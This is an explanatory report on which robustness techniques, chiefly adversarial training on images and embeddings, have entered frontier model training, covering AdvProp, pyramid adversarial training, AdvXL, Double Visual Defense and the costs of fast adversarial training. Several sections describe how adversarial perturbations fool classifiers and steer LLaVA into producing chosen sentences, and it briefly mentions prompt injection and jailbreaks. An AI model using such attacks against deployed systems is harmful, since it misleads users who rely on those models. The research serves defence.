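# Which robustness techniques have entered the training of frontier vision and language models

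## What counts as a robustness technique, and what counts as adoption?

Robustness in machine learning is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are adversarial or unfamiliar. Adversarial inputs are images or text that someone has altered on purpose to make the model fail. Unfamiliar inputs come from ordinary change, such as a new camera or a rare event on the road. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, treat the two as parts of one problem. Researchers have proposed training methods for one or the other for more than a decade, but far fewer of these methods have been used in frontier models, which are built by leading laboratories and are among the most capable of their time. The evidence of which methods were used comes mostly from training recipes, which are published accounts of a model's data, objectives, optimiser and training stages.

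### The stages of a training recipe

A neural network turns an input into an output using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The loss is a number that grows with the model's mistakes, and the optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text.

Developers train models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a fully open release of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Pretraining, the first stage, took most of the computing and ran that model through 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other broad material. Mid-training kept the same objective, predicting the next token, for about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective data, while the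 team raised the length of text the model could take in to 512,000 tokens. Post-training then shaped the model's behaviour. The team first used reinforcement learning, in which a checking program scores the model's attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. This produced five specialists in areas such as search and tool use. The team merged their weights into a single model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked demonstrations.

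*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, follows a similar sequence on a smaller scale, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the context window. Vision models go through comparable stages on images, often paired with text.

The significance of adopting a method depends on the stage of training at which it is used. The fine-tuning round for the largest K2-Horizon model used about 330 billion tokens, or about 2% of the pretraining count. A method used only in that round affects a small part of the training, though it may change the finished model's behaviour a good deal.

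### Adversarial examples and distribution shift

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each of its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and chose the direction of each shift to raise the loss of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon instead of a panda. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still uses this example.

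Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size *m*. Moving every input by a tiny amount ε in the unfavourable direction changes the sum by ε times *m* times *n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so changes too small to see can change the sum by a large amount.

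A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use, and it can occur without an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a driving system that has learned from ordinary stop signs at junctions. It should disregard a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one on somebody's shirt. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, measures the damage as the gap between a model's performance on familiar data and on shifted data. It includes datasets where ordinarily trained models showed a large gap and leaves out other real shifts where they did not, so it is good evidence that shifts can harm performance but poor evidence of how often they do.

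### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *x* an input, *y* the right answer and *L* the loss. 𝒟 is the distribution the examples come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. Since nobody has the whole distribution, developers average over their training set instead, which is called empirical risk minimisation. A model can score very well on this measure and still fail on inputs that are rare under 𝒟, and a good score doesn't guarantee good performance on inputs from other distributions.

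Adversarial training, which is training a model on attacks generated against it or against a similar model, places a second optimisation inside the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. Read from the inside out, the formula takes the most harmful allowed change for each example, averages the resulting losses, and chooses the parameters that make that average small. For images, 𝒮 usually limits the change in each pixel to a small fixed amount ε. If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no attack within 𝒮 will succeed. This guarantee does not cover changes outside 𝒮, such as rotating the image.

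Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, using the sign of the gradient to add or subtract ε at each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps from a random starting point and pulled the image back into 𝒮 after each one. To check the search, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that it gets near the worst case, though it could still miss an isolated and much worse point. During training, the developer attacks a batch of examples using the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked batch, and repeats with the next batch.

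Adversarial training differs from adding random noise because it searches for the worst case. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Two networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

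Text can't be changed by tiny amounts such as 0.007, as pixel values can. When developers apply adversarial training to a language model's text, 𝒮 becomes in effect the set of things an attacker might write, and another program has to search through it. Both this and the pixel version are input-space adversarial training, because they alter the input itself. Embedding-space adversarial training makes small continuous changes to the vectors that a language model uses to represent its input tokens. Papers often use "adversarial training" for any of these, and a laboratory may well have adopted one but not the others.

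### Where a technique comes from

A method can make a model more robust even if it didn't come from robustness research. The classification below is therefore based on what each technique's inventors proposed it for, not on whether it improves robustness.

Adversarial training is the clearest case of a technique first proposed for robustness, although Goodfellow and colleagues presented it both as a defence and as a regulariser, a way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Training methods designed for distribution shift also count as robustness techniques.

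Sharpness-aware minimisation has the same worst-case mathematics and a different aim. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it to improve performance on new data of the ordinary kind, by seeking parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Up to a change of letters, *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives the objective as

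$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\nu)$$

where ν is a change to the weights, ρ caps its size and *L*<sub>train</sub> is the loss over the training set. The likeness to adversarial training is plain, down to the shortcut of replacing the loss by a straight-line approximation to find the worst change. But the change falls on the weights, and one change serves the whole training set, whereas in adversarial training every image gets its own. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this min-max type back to the statistician Abraham Wald, long before anyone attacked a neural network. A shared formula is thus weak evidence of descent. Zhao and colleagues, for their part, list adversarial perturbation of weights among the strategies for improving adversarial training, so much the same operation can also serve robustness directly.

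Some techniques, such as weight averaging, come only partly from robustness research. Weight averaging combines several trained versions of a model by averaging their parameters. *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* (2024) groups it with sharpness-aware minimisation as a way of finding flat regions of the loss, and notes its use both in ordinary supervised learning and in domain generalisation, the study of models that must cope with kinds of data absent from their training. Data augmentation, which means training on modified copies of the data, is even harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues include several generic forms in their survey, including mixup, which overlays two images and blends their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, but practitioners also use both to raise ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish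 most augmentation, which imitates changes expected in the test data, such as a shifted object, from adversarial training, which uses inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally.

### Degrees of adoption, and reasons for it

Adoption comes in degrees, and four are worth keeping apart:

- Academic papers only: researchers have published the method, and no leading laboratory has reported trying it.
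- Tested by a leading laboratory: the laboratory has run experiments with it, at whatever scale, without putting it into a leading model that it released.
- Used in a released leading model: a recipe or similar document states that the method was part of that model's training.
- Common across laboratories: several of them state its use in their leading models.

The second degree is easy to reach. Adversarial training on images has qualified since 2014, because Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy all worked at Google when they tested it on handwritten digits. A method used to train a released research model does not reach the third degree if the model was never among the most capable of its time. Using a method to train a separate filter is not enough either. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, surrounds its models with classifiers that make harmful help harder to obtain, but a robustness method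 used to train such a classifier would not count as part of the training of the model behind it.

The reason for adoption matters as much as the degree. A developer may adopt a method to make a model more robust or to make it more capable at ordinary tasks. In the early MNIST experiments, adversarial training did both. It reduced errors on attacked digits and also lowered the error rate on clean ones from 0.94% to 0.84% of the 10,000 test images. With a larger network, the clean error rate fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. This is capability spillover, an improvement on ordinary tasks from a method first developed for robustness. Here the improvement was in clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked inputs. These results come from one small, easy dataset, so they are weak evidence of what the same method does to a large model.

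Adoption is direct evidence of spillover only when a developer uses a robustness technique to improve capability, because only then has the developer judged the gain in ordinary performance large enough to justify using it. When a developer adopts a technique for robustness, capability may improve, stay the same, or fall by an amount the developer chose to accept. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a current frontier language model, describes adversarial training meant to strengthen resistance to malicious instructions while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks, which is a weaker goal than improving that ability. This distinction matters to a long-running dispute over whether robustness work speeds up capabilities, because counting every adopted method would make the spillover look larger than the evidence supports.

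A technique's origins can also make adoption harder to judge. The K2-Horizon team averaged its final pretraining checkpoints instead of gradually lowering the learning rate, the size of the optimiser's steps. This used weight averaging for ordinary training, and whether robustness research deserves any of the credit depends on the technique's history, which a training recipe has no reason to cover.

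### What a published recipe can prove

A developer's statement that it used a method is good evidence of use, but measuring how much the method helped requires comparing the same model with and without it. Statements also vary in how specific they are. The GPT-6 Astra card names adversarial training as a defence against prompt injection, where text or images in a model's input are meant to make it follow unauthorised instructions. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the card credits only "new robustness safety training techniques". But OpenAI adds that half of its fixed test prompts came from an attacker that had not generated training data. It is fairly safe to infer that other attackers did generate training data, though this is slightly weaker evidence than a direct statement.

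A developer's silence about a method is much harder to interpret. How strongly it suggests that the method wasn't used depends on how likely the developer would have been to mention it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the probability of use is 50% before considering the silence. If the developer mentions one in five of the methods it uses, silence lowers that probability to about 44%. If it mentions nineteen in twenty, silence lowers it to about 5%.

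Closed laboratories look more like the first case. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, on a partly revised and stricter set of questions. Roughly half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points on how a model is made, which cover data, computing and methods. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model.

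Documents from 2026 fit the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its section on training data and process takes up less than one page. It says that the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" in the later stages. European law has prompted some extra disclosure, but about data rather than training methods. In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI had to choose among three ranges for the amount of training text, and selected the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens.

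Developers also disclose more about some topics than others. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic 80% for disclosing mitigations, the measures developers add in post-training against known risks, and zero for disclosing data properties and compute. A laboratory that trains against attacks has a reason to say so, because customers and regulators want to hear it, but one that found the same training useful for mathematics or coding may well keep quiet. Published documents are therefore more likely to reveal adoption for robustness than adoption for capability, which is the kind that would show spillover.

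An open release makes it easier to tell whether a technique was used when the report doesn't mention it. K2-Horizon comes with its training code, logs and 380 checkpoints, so readers can check whether a method was part of its training. But it may not be representative of frontier models, because its makers compare the largest model mainly with other open-weight models, and the strongest models of late 2026 come from laboratories that publish far less.

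## Has any leading vision model been trained on adversarial images?

Yes. The clearest case dates from November 2019, when Google released a set of image classifiers it had trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. The largest classifier set a record on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, for models that used no extra training data. Google's researchers wanted higher accuracy on ordinary images, not security. Other large laboratories ran follow-up experiments with the same aim. Academic groups later trained much bigger models on adversarial images, mainly to make them resist attacks.

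### AdvProp and the EfficientNets

Training on attacked images usually lowers accuracy on clean ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University trained EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized network, only on attacked images. It classified 78.2% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. The researchers suspected that attacked images differ statistically from clean ones, and that batch normalisation, a common network component, works poorly on a mixture of the two.

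A batch normalisation layer rescales each value *h* inside the network by comparing it with the corresponding values for the other images in the batch:

$$h' = a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, and *a* and *b* are a scale and an offset that the network learns. If half the batch consists of attacked images, μ and σ may describe neither half well. The team's method, AdvProp, therefore gives the network two copies of every such layer, one for clean images and one for attacked images. All the other weights serve both. Each training step has three parts:

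1. Attack the current batch, running the network with the layers reserved for attacked images.
2. Run the clean images through the main layers and the attacked copies through the reserved ones.
3. Add the two losses together and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

After training, the developer discards the reserved layers, so the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The attacks were mild, and in the main experiments they changed each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels, in up to five steps.

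AdvProp helped larger networks more, adding at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy to the EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points to those larger than B4. EfficientNet-B7 rose from 84.5%, the best published result for the family, to 85.2%. The team then built a larger network, B8, and AdvProp raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%. That beat an earlier model that had more than nine times as many parameters and was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Gains were larger on unfamiliar data. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult but unaltered photographs, B7 improved from 37.7% to 44.7%.

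The separate layers explain less of this gain than the design suggests, at least in the biggest networks. When Xie and colleagues trained B7 on the same mixture of clean and mildly attacked images with a single set of normalisation layers, it reached 85.1% on ImageNet. Separating the layers added only 0.1 points there, although it added 4.3 on ImageNet-A. The separate layers mattered more for ResNets, an older type of network. Training ResNets on the mixture without them lowered clean accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by between 0.4 and 0.8.

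Google's November 2019 release notes for the *EfficientNets* list checkpoints trained with AdvProp. This puts AdvProp at the third degree of adoption, use in a released leading model, although the model led on one benchmark and was a research classifier with 88 million parameters. AdvProp was also adopted to improve capability, so the 0.7-point gain is direct evidence of a small spillover.

Some EfficientNets were trained with methods other than AdvProp. In February 2020, Google released a set trained with NoisyStudent, in which a model learns from labels that another model has assigned. That same month, the changelog of *(Generic) EfficientNets for PyTorch*, a library that converts Google's weights to a different programming framework, listed a new B8, distinct from the AdvProp B8. It was trained with RandAugment, which applies random edits to ordinary images. Within about three months,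 users could choose between a B8 trained on adversarial images and one trained without them.

The method did not spread to flagship models generally either, according to Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) of the University of Maryland and Meta AI. They wrote in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* that the heavy computation required had kept AdvProp and its best-known successor out of standard training pipelines. This is the judgement of researchers in the field, some of them at a leading laboratory, and they did not support it with a survey of training recipes.

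### Follow-up work at Google, DeepMind and Meta

Google Research developed the successor, Pyramid Adversarial Training. It was designed for vision transformers, so it had to work without batch normalisation, which they do not use. Vision transformers were then displacing designs like EfficientNet. They cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, began from a weakness of pixel attacks. An attack that may change every pixel independently can erase the object in the picture if it is strong enough, and training on the result does harm. Brightening a whole photograph also changes every pixel a good deal, but a dog in it is still recognisably a dog. The pyramid attack combines small free changes with large structured ones:

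$$x^{a} = \text{clip}\Big(x+\sum_{s} m_s\,\text{clip}_{\epsilon}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

The sum runs over three scales *s*. At the finest scale, each pixel gets its own change δ. At the coarser scales, all the pixels in a 16-by-16 or 32-by-32 square share the same change. The inner clipping limits every δ to the same small range ε. The multipliers *m* then make the changes to these squares ten and twenty times as large, respectively, as those to single pixels, and the outer clipping keeps the result a valid image.

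The attack pushes the network towards a random label because, when it pushed away from the right one, the network learned to recognise the attack itself and did better on attacked images. The training also uses dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Earlier work usually turned dropout off for attacked images, but Herrmann and colleagues used the same random selection for a clean image and its attacked copy. Accuracy reached 81.71% with this matched dropout, compared with 79.92% for ordinary training and 79.43% without dropout on the attacked copies.

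Those figures are for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on ImageNet alone. Training with an ordinary pixel attack and matched dropout gave 80.42%, and training with random noise in the pyramid structure gave only 80.06%, so most of the gain came from searching for harmful changes. With pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a superset of about 13 million images, and a final round of training on clean ImageNet images, the gain was about half as large, from 84.42% to 85.35%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A still rose substantially, from 55.77% to 62.44%.

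The size of the gain depends heavily on the training recipe used as the baseline. When DeepMind researchers added the pyramid attack to a stronger ordinary recipe for ViT-B/16, the result rose from 82.64% to 83.14%, a gain of 0.5 points. Chiang and colleagues tested the five-step version on a smaller transformer and found that it added 1.28 points with light augmentation of the training images, but 0.26 with strong augmentation. Adversarial images seem to provide some of the same benefit as other augmentation, so a developer who already uses the best available augmentation has less to gain from them.

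Chiang and colleagues' variant learns a single pyramid pattern for the entire dataset rather than one for each image. Each training step can improve the pattern slightly, using gradients that training already computes. This took about twice as long as ordinary training, compared with seven times as long for the five-step version. It raised accuracy by 0.44 points with strong augmentation. The pyramid structure was essential, since a plain shared pattern made the model worse.

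Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal at DeepMind questioned the explanation behind AdvProp in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (2022). They trained a ResNet with one shared μ and σ for all images but separate *a* and *b* for clean and attacked ones. It matched AdvProp on both kinds of image. Clean and attacked images therefore need only a few separate learned parameters, not separate batch statistics, and those parameters don't have to be in a normalisation layer.

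A vision transformer needs the fewest such parameters if they are confined to the classification token, a learned vector that the network processes alongside the image patches. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two of these tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared everything else. The second token added 768 parameters to a model of 86 million. The final classifier in their set-up doesn't read the token, so the token affects the result only through how the network processes the patches. When training put slightly more weight on attacked images than on clean ones, clean accuracy rose from 82.64% to 83.76%. The baseline already used a strong recipe, so this gain counts against the idea that good augmentation makes adversarial images useless. The method also helped on seven other datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where accuracy rose from 94.63% to 97.07%.

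The model's accuracy on attacked images depends on which token it is given. With the token for attacked images, the best version classified 52.19% of them correctly. With the token for clean images, an otherwise similar version managed 0.01%. The clean-image token gives the best accuracy on clean images but no protection against attack, even though the network saw attacked images throughout its training. Adversarial training can therefore improve a model's accuracy on clean images without making it harder to fool. Herrmann and colleagues said that adversarial robustness was not their concern, nor that of AdvProp's inventors.

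Blending the two tokens gives intermediate behaviour. A blend of nine parts clean to one part adversarial averaged 61.23% accuracy over ImageNet and seven variants, including sketches and corrupted photographs, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training. So the approach could help a developer who cared about distribution shift but not about attackers.

CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, made the pyramid paper a finalist for its best paper award, and Google published the code. But the models were small or mid-sized experimental transformers, and the pyramid paper set records for accuracy under distribution shift, not for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Pyramid Adversarial Training and the DeepMind adapters belong at the second degree, tested by a leading laboratory. The shared-pattern variant also belongs there because Meta took part in it.

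### VILLA and the question of what counts as an image

Microsoft tried adversarial training on a model of images and text in 2020. In *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied a method called VILLA to UNITER, then the best-performing model on many tasks that combine pictures and language, such as answering questions about a photograph. A separate object detector, which stayed fixed, turned regions of the picture into vectors for UNITER, and VILLA perturbed those vectors rather than the raw pixels. It perturbed the vectors for words in the same way, but never both kinds at once.

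The training loss combined the ordinary loss on clean data, the loss under the worst perturbation found, and a penalty on any change in the model's confidence between the two. Gan and colleagues used the method in both pretraining and fine-tuning. For the large version of UNITER, they ran 425,000 ordinary steps and then 75,000 adversarial ones, because each adversarial step took several times as much computation. Accuracy rose from 74.02% to 74.87% on a standard visual question-answering test and from 62.8% to 65.7% on a harder test of visual common sense. In experiments with the smaller version, adversarial pretraining alone added an average of 0.51 points across six tasks, adversarial fine-tuning alone added 0.82, and the two together added 1.15.

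VILLA set records on all six tasks, and Gan and colleagues planned to release the models. On capability, it has as good a claim as AdvProp to be a leading model of its time. But its adversarial training altered embeddings and left the images unchanged, so it does not count as even partial adoption of training on adversarial images. Gan and colleagues chose this approach because they expected pixel attacks to reduce clean accuracy and had no interest in producing adversarial images as such.

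### Adversarial training on a billion images

By 2024, the large-scale work had moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Cihang Xie, who had led AdvProp as an intern at Google, was now based. He co-wrote the two main attempts to bring adversarial training to the size of modern vision models. Their main goal, unlike AdvProp's, was accuracy under attack, while preserving accuracy on clean images.

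*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented AdvXL, which reduces the compute needed for large-scale adversarial training by splitting it into two stages. The long first stage saves compute by training on billions of small images, 84 or 112 pixels across, with attacks of only one or two steps. The short second stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks, which need more compute. In tests on a smaller model, adding a brief second stage raised clean accuracy from 68.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 52.5%. Starting with weak attacks did almost no lasting damage as long as stronger ones followed.

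The team's largest model was a vision transformer with about one billion parameters, roughly five times the size of any earlier adversarially trained model that they knew of. They trained it on ImageNet and on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The web images have no category labels, so a fixed text encoder turned each caption into a vector, and the image model learned to match an attacked image to the vector of its own caption. The first stage of training covered 5.12 billion samples and the second covered about 45 million.

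The finished model classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, with changes of at most 4 levels per pixel, it still got 71.0% right, compared with a previous best of 59.6%. It also did well against kinds of perturbation absent from its training, scoring 70.4% when the limit was on the total squared change instead of the change per pixel. These gains required increasing model size and data together. On ImageNet alone, a bigger transformer was slightly less robust than a smaller one, but it became the more robust of the two once the team added ImageNet-21K.

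AdvXL is strong evidence that adversarial training can scale, but much weaker evidence about spillover, because Wang and colleagues compared their model only with other adversarially trained models, not with an otherwise identical model trained on clean images alone. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is high for a robust model, but using a billion parameters and a billion images would have raised accuracy anyway. No large laboratory's model came out of the project. Google only supplied computing, through its research programmes. The non-profit Center for AI Safety also supplied computing, and a gift from the funder Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work.

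A year later, in *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory extended the idea to models that combine vision and language. They worked with two widely used designs, CLIP and LLaVA. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match images with captions. LLaVA attaches a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which can then answer questions about pictures. Earlier attempts to harden CLIP had briefly trained a finished model on attacked ImageNet pictures, which made it more robust but worse on other kinds of image. *Double Visual Defense* instead used adversarial training in both main stages of training.

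The first stage was pretraining from scratch. An attack changed each image to match the wrong caption, and the image encoder learned to find the right one. The text encoder had already been trained on clean data and stayed fixed. Over three rounds, image size rose from 112 to 336 pixels and the attacks went from two steps to four. Training used 5.12 billion samples in the first round and 640 million in the other two. The whole run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

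The second stage was adversarial instruction tuning. The attack altered the picture to make LLaVA predict the wrong next word of its answer, and the team trained it to give the correct answer anyway. The order of the stages mattered, because training collapsed when the team tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4 levels, the new CLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier hardened version and 0% for OpenAI's CLIP. On a set of questions about photographs, with attacks of up to 8 levels, the ordinary LLaVA scored zero, the version with the robust encoder scored 41.1%, and the version with both defences scored 52.4%. Attackers also tried to make LLaVA produce a particular sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With changes of up to 16 levels, they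 succeeded in all 60 attempts against the ordinary model and in 2 of 60 against the model with both defences.

The effect on ordinary accuracy is less clear. Wang and colleagues describe their models as suitable "drop-in replacements" for CLIP and LLaVA in many cases. On clean images, the new encoder scored higher than OpenAI's on some datasets, such as one of car models (91.7% against 79.4%), but slightly lower on ImageNet (74.8% against 76.6%) and much lower on satellite photographs (37.8% against 61.4%). The new encoder was also a larger network trained on more than twice as many images, so nobody can tell how much of any difference came from the adversarial training without a clean-trained model of the same size and data. The LLaVA results suggest that adversarial training reduces accuracy modestly. Accuracy on clean questions was 76.6% with OpenAI's encoder and 75.9% with the robust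 one, and it dropped to 69.4% after the stronger form of adversarial instruction tuning.

Both projects have reached only the first degree of adoption, academic papers. A large laboratory had tested adversarial images before, but not in this form or at this scale. Offering a replacement for CLIP is not evidence that any developer accepted it.

### Flagship models after AdvProp

The best evidence about later flagship models comes from specialists' accounts of their field, which agree with Chiang and colleagues' 2023 remark. When AdvXL appeared in January 2024, the largest adversarially trained vision models had about 200 million parameters, while ordinary vision transformers had reached 22 billion. Double Visual Defense, published in January 2025, reports only two earlier attempts to harden CLIP, both short fine-tuning runs on ImageNet. If a leading laboratory had publicly announced adversarial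 pretraining of a flagship image encoder, these specialists would very probably have known about it.

This evidence is too old to show whether the models of 2025 and 2026 were trained on adversarial images. Most frontier systems now take images as well as text, but closed laboratories disclose so little that not mentioning adversarial images would be weak evidence that they didn't use them. A mention of "adversarial training" would not be enough to show that they did, since the term refers to training against malicious instructions in the GPT-6 Astra card. A second case like AdvProp would need a training recipe stating that the developer trained the released model on adversarially altered images.

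## Why did training on adversarial images not become standard?

There are four plausible explanations. Attacking every training image takes a lot of computation, the resulting models tend to be less accurate on clean images, adding more computation improves robustness only slightly, and few developers may have needed protection against altered pixels. The evidence is fairly direct for the first three and mostly circumstantial for the fourth.

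### The cost of attacking every batch

A network learns by running each batch of images forwards and then backwards. The forward pass produces predictions and a loss. The backward pass produces gradients, which tell the optimiser how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attack step needs the same two passes, except that the attacker wants to know how the loss responds to each pixel. With *K* attack steps before every update, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore put the cost at

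$$\frac{\text{cost of adversarial training}}{\text{cost of ordinary training}}\approx K+1$$

Using two steps to generate each adversarial image roughly triples the compute needed for training, and using seven multiplies it by eight. One earlier team used 30 steps on ImageNet, which took 31 times the ordinary compute and required 128 GPUs.

Measured times are somewhat lower. Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and seven-step training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, two-step training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

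The *K* + 1 rule is too high because it treats all backward passes as equally expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count the arithmetic more finely. In ordinary training, the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so an update costs three units. An attack step costs only two, because it doesn't need gradients for the weights. On this count the ratio is

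$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

or about 5.7 for seven steps and 2.3 for two. The measured times fall between the two formulas. Bartoldson and colleagues' own ten-step training costs nine times as much as ordinary training, because their loss also compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, which takes extra passes.

Even at the lowest of these multiples, a laboratory with a fixed pretraining budget would have to train a much smaller model, or use much less data, to include the attacks.

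### Cheaper methods and how they fail

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training updates the weights and the pixels at the same time, because the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also compute them for the pixels with almost no extra computation. One update gives only a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch *m* times in a row and strengthens the attack each time. To compensate, it divides the number of passes through the dataset by *m*, which keeps the total computation about the same as for ordinary training.

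On CIFAR-10, free training with *m* = 8 took 785 minutes, and the model classified about 46% of attacked images correctly, the same as with seven-step training. On ImageNet, free training saved time but reduced accuracy. Against changes of up to 4 brightness levels, a ResNet-50 with free training scored 31.8% under attack, compared with 36.4% after two-step training, and it was 3.9 points worse on clean images. Repeating batches more often reduced clean accuracy further.

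Free training also lost much of its speed advantage once researchers applied better training schedules to competing methods. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) raised and then lowered the learning rate over a short run and did some of the arithmetic at lower precision. With these changes, seven-step training and free training both took about 17 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

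Wong and colleagues' own method took six minutes. It returns to the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues had used in 2014, which other researchers had dismissed because models trained on it failed against multi-step attacks. The change is to start from a random point within the allowed range:

1. Add a random change of up to ε to each pixel.
2. Take one step of 1.25ε per pixel in the direction that raises the loss.
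3. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and train on the result.

"Fast is better than free" describes a form of adversarial training in which each pass through the data takes twice as much computation as in ordinary training. With this method, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. It was as accurate under attack as one trained with free adversarial training, an earlier method that took 52 hours.

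But in single-step training, accuracy under multi-step attacks can suddenly drop to zero, a failure Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. When they lengthened the step from 1.25ε to 2ε, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 86% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked images, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would not notice the failure. They think the network had become robust only to changes that move pixels by the full ε. Stopping training early preserved some robustness, but clean accuracy was then only 71%.

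*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that even with a random start, the collapse returns when the allowed changes are larger. The random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and a single straight-line step is a better guide to the loss over short distances. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) notes that other remedies add a lot of computation, in some cases as much as multi-step training. Catastrophic overfitting was still an active research problem in June 2026, when *SORA* (2026) used plain single-step training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid it.

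So a developer could reduce the compute to about twice that of ordinary training, but only with a method that might fail without warning. Using two or three attack steps is a safer compromise.

### Lost accuracy on clean images

Shafahi and colleagues accepted some loss of clean accuracy because of what they called "fundamental tradeoffs between robustness and generalization", citing Tsipras and colleagues among others. To see how such a conflict can arise, suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using one strong clue and 100 faint ones. The strong clue has a value of +1 or −1 and points to the right animal 90% of the time. Each faint clue has an average value of 0.3 in the right direction, but random noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost hides it.

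Averaging the faint clues shrinks the noise to 0.1, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time and ordinary training will favour it. If an attacker can shift every clue by up to 0.6, the strong clue keeps its sign, but the average of the faint ones can move from 0.3 to −0.3. A classifier that relies on that average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training would push the classifier towards the strong clue, which gives 90% accuracy with or without an attack. More data doesn't help in this example, because the faint clues really are useful on clean inputs and still mislead the classifier under attack.

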